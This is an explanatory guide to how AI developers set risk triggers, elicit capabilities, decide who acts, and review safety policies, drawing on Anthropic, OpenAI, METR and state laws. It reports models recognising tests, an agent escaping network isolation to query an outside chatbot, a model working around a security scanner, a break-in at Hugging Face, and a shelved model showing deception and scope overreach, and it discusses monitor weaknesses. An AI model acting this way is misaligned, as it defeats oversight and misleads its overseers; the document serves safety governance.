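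Two broader indices of capability haven't broken trend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this difference arises because models vary in how well they use additional output tokens. To answer a similar question in April, Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results and checked how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. A company could do the same with the next few models. In the meantime, the break in loss is a good reason to retest early and recalculate doubling times, but a weak reason to change a rating.

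Comparing loss between companies is harder because each splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Only the second model would seem to have reached that range. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models, which use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, would look misleadingly close to any shared limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove this particular distortion.

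Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A trigger that imposes extra requirements when a model reaches a low loss could have the same effect inside a single company, so the company should add a second trigger based on the finished model's capabilities.

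### Weak elicitation

Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step before answering) and best-of-N (keeping the best of several attempts). It thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated its models' capabilities, and it began tracking such gaps. The problem persisted in 2026, when a different test setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by thirty points.

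Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase a model's chance of success. If a model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The 65 percent figure is the relevant one for threats in which an attacker can try again.

Staff should rerun the test with larger budgets and better tools until the score stops rising. If it is still rising when the money runs out, they should record the score as a minimum and compare a higher estimate with the trigger. They should also record the budget. Otherwise, a later tester who spends ten times as much may attribute a higher score to a better model when it came from better elicitation.

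### Tests that top out

A test stops being useful for tracking progress once the best models pass nearly all of it. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a few successes or failures can change the result a lot. METR no longer gives precise estimates above that level.

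SWE-bench Verified's tasks were also difficult to keep out of a model's training data because they came from widely discussed open-source projects, according to an OpenAI explanation quoted by the software company Tessl. OpenAI said that at high scores, further gains no longer reliably reflected better performance on real work.

Organizations can prepare for this by setting a trigger for starting work on a harder test. AISI needed five months to build its Zero Energy range. If ability doubles every 105 days, it grows about 2.7-fold in five months. So if a set of tasks becomes unreliable at 16 hours, work on harder tasks should start when the best model reaches about 6 hours. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR tested Mythos Preview only a month later. When the new tasks are ready, testers should run at least one model on both sets so they can compare old results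 with new ones. Keeping some tasks private also helps, because a model that does much better on the public tasks may have seen them in training.

Sometimes no adequate test is available. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had committed to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, rather than rely on those judgments alone.

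### Models that suspect a test

Models now often suspect that they are being tested, so their results can understate the risk. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. In November, METR described a study in which AI investigators explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait.

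Measuring how much this changes behavior is harder. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without one, readers can't tell how far to discount a good result.

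A company can estimate how much obvious signs of a test change a model's behavior by running the same scenarios with and without them. If the model misbehaves in 3 percent of runs with the signs and 6 percent of runs without them, the company will need about 750 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably. This measures only the effect of the signs the company removed, and any that remain may also affect the model's behavior.

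Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's misbehavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model thought the situation was simulated, because Mythos 5 had so often reached that conclusion on invalid grounds.

### Activity nobody watches

A monitoring report with no incidents is reassuring only about the activity it covers. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, didn't cover the model that broke into Hugging Face. The arithmetic for clean results doesn't extend to unmonitored activity, because 3,000 clean runs in one department can't be used to estimate the risk in another where the agents have different tools and tasks.

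*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends that developers, at a minimum, log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyze the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. Staff can check that the logs are complete by comparing them with a record kept for another purpose, such as the computing bill. If the bill shows 10,000 agent runs and the logs contain 8,000, coverage is 80 percent, and someone should find the missing 2,000. A trigger could require a review whenever coverage falls below a set level.

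The monitors need testing too, and METR has red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. AISI says that one advanced AI agent usually reviews another's actions and written reasoning, and warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In September, METR published a useful example of how to check a monitor that blocks individual actions. It lists the claims that must hold for the monitor to work, the evidence for each claim and the remaining gaps. A company can add the claims it is least sure of to its own table of triggers.

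### CENTRY and continual risk estimates

A person has to interpret most of these measurements. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that would instead update a risk estimate after every interaction. CENTRY treats the AI system it monitors as a black box. Its inputs are what that system receives, what that system does in response, and the restrictions CENTRY has already imposed. It starts with prior risk ratings for the system's datasets, hardware and models.

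CENTRY predicts the next interaction, then scores how unexpected the actual one was, using the same calculation as pretraining loss. An event it gave a 50 percent chance scores 0.69, and one it gave a 1 percent chance scores 4.6. It infers which of the three sources might explain the behavior so far, rates each from 0 to 1, and adjusts its predictions. If a rating exceeds the organization's limit for that source, CENTRY can respond, for example by restricting a dataset, reducing computing power or switching to a safer model.

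Banerjee and Raju emphasize that surprise is not the same as risk. Some unexpected actions are harmless, and routine actions can cause harm. CENTRY also stores its explanations as provisional records. It should learn from them as established cases only after other evidence, such as an audit, supports them. Otherwise, it could learn from explanations that are wrong.

The method resembles the yearly updating of the duck models, except that the duck managers can count ducks. CENTRY never observes risk directly, so its guarantees depend on how often its ratings miss a real danger. One of the theorems makes this explicit:

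chance that true risk exceeds its limit ≤ chance that it does so while the rating looks acceptable + chance that the rating exceeds its limit

If those chances are 2 and 3 percent, the total is at most 5 percent. But someone has to establish the 2 percent from cases where investigators have independently worked out the true risk. Showing that such misses occur in under 1 percent of cases would take about 300 cases without a miss.

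Banerjee and Raju support the design with theorems and an illustrative example. Their list of contributions doesn't include a trial on a deployed AI system, so we don't know how often the design would miss dangers or raise false alarms in practice. The theorems also depend on strong assumptions. For example, CENTRY can identify the source of a problem only if faults in the data, hardware and model affect behavior in distinguishable ways. Under simplified conditions, telling two possible sources apart with 95 percent confidence takes about 40 independent observations if the fault shifts behavior by as much as the normal random variation, and about 4,000 if the shift is a tenth as large.

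The choice of sources is a more immediate problem for the coding agent, whose risk rose in April because it received passwords for live systems. CENTRY's basic version has no separate rating for tools or access. Banerjee and Raju say users can add such sources, but until someone has tested a version with them, the company would do better to keep the daily access check.

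## Step four: decide who acts when a trigger is reached

Suppose the coding agent makes a second real outage worse, which is one of the triggers in its table. The head of operations reviews each outage, and the operations team wanted the agent. If only the head of operations may declare the trigger reached, the company is relying on that person to report a result that will take away the team's help at night. If nobody has agreed what happens next, the agent will keep its passwords while people arrange a meeting.

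### A decision path for the coding agent

A company can settle these matters before any trigger goes off. With invented details, the path might look like this:

| Time after the second bad outage | What happens | Who |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Declares the trigger reached. The agent loses its live passwords and can only suggest repairs | Any one of the on-call engineer, the security engineer and the head of operations |
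| Within 2 working days | May dispute the measurement in writing | Head of operations |
| Within 7 days | Restores the passwords, adds safeguards or raises the rating | Chief technology officer, after a recommendation from the security engineer |
| Day 8, if there is no decision | The rating rises and the passwords stay revoked | Automatic |
| At any time | May overrule the result for up to 14 days, in writing | Chief executive, who must tell the board |

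Raising an objection doesn't restore the agent's passwords. The objection also has to dispute the measurement, for example by arguing that a power cut made the outage worse. Needing the agent for Friday's launch may be a good reason to decide quickly, but it has no bearing on whether the agent worsened two outages.

If any one of three people can declare the trigger reached, the company is much less likely to miss a real problem. Suppose each person has a 70 percent chance of noticing and reporting a real problem, and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. If they act independently, the company catches 97 percent of real problems and has a 14 percent chance of a false alarm. If all three had to agree, it would catch only 34 percent. Colleagues who share a deadline aren't fully independent, so the real gain is smaller. Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for redactions. If the chief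 executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the company's trust judges that a risk report omits too much, Anthropic must treat the report as "significantly redacted", which can lead to an outside review.

### Interim safeguards

Interim safeguards have to work before anyone knows whether the alarm is real, so they should be quick and easy to undo, and should cause only tolerable disruption if the alarm is false. They also need preparation. The company can revoke the agent's passwords at night only if a person is on call to repair outages by hand. Stopping the agent halfway through a database repair could make the outage worse, so the procedure needs to include handing the repair over to that person.

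Stopping an AI agent can take much longer than detecting a problem, as happened at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an agent in training found a gap in a network that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

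OpenAI also has a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. If the Control Room fails, the output of OpenAI's most advanced research models stops too. A company with such a switch still needs to decide who may use it, or hours could pass before anyone gives the order.

### Who holds these roles at the developers

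METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists oversight arrangements and conditions for halting development among the features developers' policies share. The policies differ in who decides.

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft each risk report and ask colleagues to criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterward, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

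This gives the officer a great deal of power. The same person proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations. Anthropic partly addresses this conflict of interest by letting staff report violations anonymously, or to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member.

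OpenAI separates advice from decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The group can't stop a release by itself, but leaders who reject its advice may have to explain why to the committee. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils were to approve response plans. The framework listed several possible councils, including an AGI Safety Council, but didn't specify which would have the final say.

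Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, objects that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can usually decide as they like, whatever the risk report concludes. He would require the board and the trust to approve any substantial increase in capability, and would give some technical staff a veto. Williams and Freund also suggest board approval above a certain capability level, which they think would add relatively little burden. Every extra veto can block a harmless release, and a board that meets quarterly can't decide within seven days unless it delegates the decision to a few members.

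Governments may also intervene. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one by one, because of security concerns. A decision path should specify who answers such a request.

### Why companies are slow to act, and what it costs to fix

AI companies have some of the same reasons to delay as the agencies that managed fisheries and forests, but they have shorter deadlines and closer competitors.

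By the time the last safety tests finish, a company may have announced a launch date and promised the model to customers, which makes a bad result hard to accept. It can instead run the decisive tests before announcing a date, and plan for some of them to fail. If one release in five fails and repairs take six weeks, the average delay is 1.2 weeks per release. The company can allow for that in its schedule, although its sales staff will have to work without firm dates.

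Another reason is that the evidence is hardly ever conclusive. By the formula in step two, a manager who wants to be 90 percent sure before adding safeguards is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. Few people would defend that ratio for a biological weapon. The remedy is to agree beforehand which result is enough to act on, and to apply the stricter safeguards when nobody can rule the danger out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections despite ambiguous evidence about biological risk, so it may have added protections it didn't need.

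In many companies, people who want to stop a product must prove that it is dangerous. OpenAI's September guidelines would reverse this for advanced training runs, since a team without safety documents could not continue. The documents take expert time, and teams may get better at writing persuasive ones without making anything safer. As Mowshowitz points out, a company can always convince itself if a release matters enough. Someone outside the team therefore has to judge the documents, and the company can limit the work by requiring them only above a certain risk level.

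No internal rule can deal with rivals who don't stop. OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants the agreement on shared limits that Pachocki proposed, but it has not settled the first limit. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that governments should change developers' incentives and help with monitoring. An agreement on shared limits would require developers to reveal more about their models, and it would protect nobody until enough of them joined.

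In the meantime, a company can choose responses that set it back less than a complete halt. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing OpenAI uses during development. On a fixed computing budget, that leaves about 17 percent less for everything else, but research continues.

### What OpenAI held back in 2026

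On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was on hold. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber capability. In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, including one in which the model deliberately worked around a security scanner. Each step had looked acceptable by itself, so the company added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

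The clearest case of a blocked release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

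The decision shows that bad safety results could stop a launch only weeks before its planned date. To judge the process, outsiders would also need to know whether OpenAI set its safety threshold before it saw the results. The loss to OpenAI was probably moderate, because the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A company with no successor nearly ready would find it harder to shelve a model.

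Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful when nobody has agreed on an absolute limit, but it can miss a slow decline. If a test can't detect a drop of one percentage point, ten releases could lose ten points in total without any of them failing. A company should also compare each model with a fixed standard.

In November, OpenAI described how its safeguards change as a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. The review between stages is the useful part for decision rights. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model can't move on until OpenAI has assessed both the model and the safeguards for the next stage. Before employees use a model outside the sandbox, it has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. One such test replays records of the company's own coding work. Before a public release, staff also review the alerts from internal use.

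These reviews require decisions for every new model, just as the duck managers must make decisions every hunting season. The reviews also treat internal use as a separate risk. A model used internally can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI calls the move out of the sandbox a major change in risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

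### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

OpenAI tightened its controls after an incident. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is harder to judge because it loosened some rules and added others. The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. The new one removed that language and turned a future security standard, strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights, into an industry-wide recommendation, but it kept the protections already in place.

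Anthropic's main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Some of the new commitments for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research, therefore depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match them or do better, and will delay if necessary. It will also try to adopt any rival's safeguard that works much better than its own at a similar cost, but it doesn't promise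 to delay to do so. Mowshowitz points out that these commitments leave out the situation he considers most likely, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it by arguing that nobody can foresee the future of AI well enough to write good binding commitments. He says a bad commitment forces a company to spend effort on the wrong safeguards, or to pause when a pause would only help less careful rivals. He thinks companies get more done with ambitious but achievable goals, and cites the work on resisting jailbreaks, which many departments supported because of the old policy. He also wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is wrong in itself.

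Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, accepts that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the rule later, but he says Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company held to account.

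Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. An earlier version also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz argues that the new policy goes further because it lets Anthropic pass a threshold first.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally. They worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

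Karnofsky and his critics are partly answering different questions. A new rule can be better than the old one even if the company owes something to people who trusted the old one.

### Learning or backsliding

A company can describe almost any revision to its rules as learning. It helps to ask whether the company gave its reason before the rule began to constrain it, whether new evidence prompted the change, who approved the change, and whether the revision also tightened anything.

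Anthropic's rewrite was fairly well timed. A narrow version of the escape clause had been public since 2023, Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and no model had yet forced the company to choose between pausing and breaking its rule. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, so that choice was getting closer. The timing of an earlier change looks worse. In May 2025, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must protect against, the same month it first activated ASL-3.

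The evidence behind the rewrite was mostly that Anthropic's tests gave ambiguous results and that it couldn't meet some security standards alone. Those are reasons to change the rule, but they don't make a stolen model less dangerous. Anthropic seems to agree, since it still recommends the stronger security to the industry.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This is better than letting one executive edit it, but nobody without ties to the company has to agree. An outside opinion published before the change took effect would be stronger evidence.

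The rewrite did tighten some things by introducing the risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and an update in April gave the trust the power to order an outside review. It helps to check whether an added requirement changes anything. A July 2026 update required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report, but its previous report had already done so. In the same update, Anthropic stopped promising to share completely unredacted reports with all regular-clearance staff and instead promised to share them with at least 200 employees.

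Dropping the fixed lists of safeguards looks like learning, but dropping the implied promise to pause looks more like Anthropic avoiding a sacrifice it had agreed to make, though its reason may be sound. Later behavior could change that judgment. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

A company that changes a rule can make the change easier to judge by recording, for the next year, what the old rule would have required. The company would have to keep running some old tests, but everyone could see which decisions the change affected.

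### Lowering a rating

A company also needs a way to lower ratings. Managers will resist a high rating more strongly if they expect it to be permanent, so on the day the company raises a rating, it should write down the conditions for lowering it.

Lowering a rating should take more evidence than raising it, partly because missing a risk usually does more harm than a false alarm. A clean record may also be due to the safeguards. If people have approved every deletion for six months and no data has been lost, that shows little about what the agent would do without them. The company can find out more by letting the agent make these decisions alone on a copy of the live system. The person who requests a lower rating often has a launch or a budget in mind, so two people outside that person's team should have to agree.

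Using different thresholds for raising and lowering a rating also keeps it from changing with every noisy result. Suppose the coding agent's true rate of serious faults is 3 percent and it proposes 400 changes a month. By chance alone, the measured rate will be above 3 percent in about four months out of ten. If the company raises the rating whenever the measured rate is above 3 percent and lowers it whenever the measured rate is below, the rating will keep switching. If it instead lowers the rating only after three months in a row at 1.5 percent or less, an agent with a true rate of 3 percent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of qualifying in any given three months. An agent whose true rate has fallen to 1 percent has about a 70 percent chance. The drawback is that an agent that has become safer keeps its restrictions for at least three months.

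A company can also relax the response without removing the trigger. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards (ASL-3) if a model became able to copy itself and adapt on its own. In October 2024, the company decided that the level of ability it had described didn't justify ASL-3. Reaching that level would instead lead to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards.

A rival's release shouldn't by itself lower a model's risk rating (see step two). Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to total risk. A company that goes ahead for competitive reasons can do the same by keeping the rating unchanged and recording who accepted the risk and when that acceptance expires.

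## Step five: schedule reviews, and review the policy itself

A company needs both scheduled and off-cycle reviews because each catches changes that the other misses. The coding agent's April rating expires on 14 May, so someone has to review it then even if nothing has gone wrong. If the agent worsens a second outage on 3 May, that review has to happen eleven days earlier.

### What the calendar catches and what events catch

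An off-cycle review can start within hours, but only if someone listed the triggering event beforehand and then notices it. Slow changes often involve no such event. People who check 400 code changes a month may read a little faster each month, without any single day's work seeming unusual. Most triggering events are also bad news, so a company that reviews ratings only after events will seldom lower a rating.

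A scheduled review doesn't depend on anyone noticing anything, but it can come late. If a company reviews a rating every 180 days and changes happen at random times, a change waits 90 days on average before anyone examines it. Suppose that off-cycle reviews catch 80 percent of important changes within a week, and the scheduled review catches the rest. The average wait is then:

0.8 × 7 days + 0.2 × 90 days ≈ 24 days

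Without the scheduled review, the company might never examine the other 20 percent.

An off-cycle review usually covers only the event that caused it. If the company spends 3 May investigating outages, it still doesn't know whether the agent's passwords or its supplier's model have changed, so it should hold the 14 May review as scheduled.

### Ratings, trigger values and the policy

A review can change a rating, the trigger values behind it, or the policy, which sets what the company measures, who decides, and what each rating requires. Suppose in May reviewers block 4 percent of the agent's code changes for serious faults, above the 3 percent trigger. In a rating review, staff ask whether the agent has become riskier. In a trigger review, they ask whether 3 percent is the right value, given how often the rate exceeds it by chance. In a policy review, they might ask whether blocked changes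 are worth counting if most of the damage now comes from faults that reviewers miss.

It is easy to keep up the narrow reviews and neglect the broad ones, as the duck managers did when they updated their models every year without testing their goal. This schedule for the coding agent, with invented details, covers all three:

| Under review | Scheduled | Off-cycle | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
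| Rating | When the record expires | The agent reaches any of its triggers | Chief technology officer |
| Trigger values | Every three months | A new estimate of the doubling time, a new version of a test, a false alarm or a miss | A manager outside operations, on the security engineer's proposal |
| Policy | Every year | Harm that no trigger covered, a second overruled trigger in a year, or a new law | Chief executive, with the board's approval |

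The company should hold these reviews separately and settle the agent's rating under the existing trigger before anyone proposes a new trigger. Otherwise, people who want to keep the agent running may raise the trigger to 5 percent and declare the problem solved.

Improved safeguards can also be a reason to review trigger values. In March 2025, Anthropic committed to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of required safeguards.

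### Anthropic's changing test cycle

Anthropic has used three different schedules since 2023. The first, described in step two, required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*. This is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so a developer that triples both increases its effective compute ninefold. A developer knows how much computing power it used, but it has to estimate the efficiency gain, for example by working out how much more computing power an older method would need to reach the same result.

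In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, clarified how to measure it, and kept the fourfold compute limit. It also concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track its compliance better. Stelling and colleagues gave the new rule full marks for test frequency because no other developer had set limits in both time and computing power.

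Three days is a small overrun, and the only account of it comes from the company. Still, a team that is always finishing one round of tests plausibly has little time to design better ones for the next. Anthropic could have addressed this without doubling the interval by running a short automated set of tests every three months and a thorough round every six. A longer interval also requires a lower trigger, according to the formula in step two.

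The compute limit partly made up for the longer interval, because it comes sooner when progress speeds up. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate it quadruples in about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. If two years' growth happened in one, effective compute would rise 81-fold and quadruple in less than four months, well before the six-month limit.

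In February 2026 Anthropic switched to publishing a risk report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report covers all the models the company has released, plus the riskier ones it uses only internally. A report may describe the situation as of 30 days before publication, so the latest public report can be seven months out of date by the time the next one appears.

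Off-cycle analyses are meant to fill that gap. Anthropic publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed. For riskier internal models, the 30-day deadline from step two applies. In both cases, the company decides what counts as "significantly".

Anthropic must also revisit past decisions in each risk report. It must discuss where its safeguards changed or departed from the previous report's description, and which of its public safety goals it missed. If it began using a riskier model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has since learned. Any company could do this with little effort, for example by reopening its three most important decisions each quarter and asking whether it would make them again.

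### Five versions in 134 days

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years. The new versions came five weeks apart on average, so Anthropic changed the policy more often than it had to publish the risk reports the policy requires.

Some of these revisions fixed problems that had no reason to wait for a yearly review. Readers of the February version noticed that one threshold had two possible meanings, and Anthropic clarified it in April. Other revisions changed the policy's substance. A second update in April gave the company's trust power to approve outside reviewers of the risk reports, and one in May redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

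Frequent revision also causes problems. Staff may follow an old version by mistake, and outsiders have to reread the policy to find out what the company still promises. A promise that may change next month gives little assurance about a model due in six months. Anthropic publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences, so readers can see what has changed but may get no advance notice.

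Governments face a similar problem. Acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late can leave people exposed to serious risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, calls this an "evidence dilemma."

A company could correct unclear wording and tighten rules at any time, but loosen rules only at the yearly policy review, after 30 days' notice, and never for a model it is already assessing. This could leave a pointless restriction in place for months, so the board might need the power to grant written exceptions.

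Readers also need to know why a policy changed. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two other frameworks and found that commitments had been weakened without clear justification. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August its framework said "we may notify". Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example in one threshold, but replaced it with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Either change might reflect something the company had learned, but an outsider can't tell. Stelling and colleagues contrast these changes with Anthropic's February rewrite, which removed a major commitment but came with a long public explanation.

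### What the law requires of developers

Three US states have passed laws that set minimum requirements for the largest developers. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers of the riskiest models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | Review of the framework | Publication of changes | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit |
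|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | At least yearly | Material changes within 30 days, with a justification | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | At least yearly | Material changes within 30 days, with a justification | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | At least yearly | Material changes within 30 days, with a justification | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly, from 2028 or 90 days after a developer qualifies, whichever is later |
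| EU code of practice | At least every 12 months | To the EU's AI Office within 5 business days; a public summary where needed to manage the risk | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | No yearly compliance audit; outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |

All three state laws include a yearly review, according to DLA Piper (2025) on California, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A year is a reasonable maximum between policy reviews but far too long between updates to a rating. If ability doubles every 105 days, it grows elevenfold in a year. The laws partly account for this by adding requirements triggered by specific events. In Illinois, for example, a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

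DLA Piper points out that California's law doesn't define "material modification". This gives a developer some freedom to decide which changes it must publish and justify, and it could describe a weaker commitment as an edit for clarity.

The deadlines for reporting incidents vary more. California's is 15 days, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and New York's is 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, summarizes the Illinois deadlines in *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. A developer covered by all of these rules needs someone who can decide within a day, including at weekends, whether an incident is reportable.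 It would also make sense to review the model's rating off-cycle whenever there is a reportable incident, since staff will be collecting the evidence anyway.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law sets rules for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. It also requires an anonymous channel for staff concerns, with monthly updates to whoever raised the concern and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. But the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls to ensure compliance, so a developer could pass with a well-documented process that keeps reaching the wrong rating.

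California's law also requires developers to describe how they revisit and update their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine could discourage precise promises, since it is probably much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to test monthly than a promise to test "as appropriate."

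### How California is revising its own law

The National Law Review reports that SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year, starting in January 2027. The legislature still has to pass them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that this process wouldn't be enough for a national law, and that federal agencies should be able to set standards themselves. New York has moved a little in that direction by giving a new state office the power to make rules under the RAISE Act.

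In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order calling for updates to California's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI products to create bioweapons, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The order was in effect an off-cycle review of the law, issued less than nine months after it took effect and before its first yearly review.

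The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers rather than letting companies write their own. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

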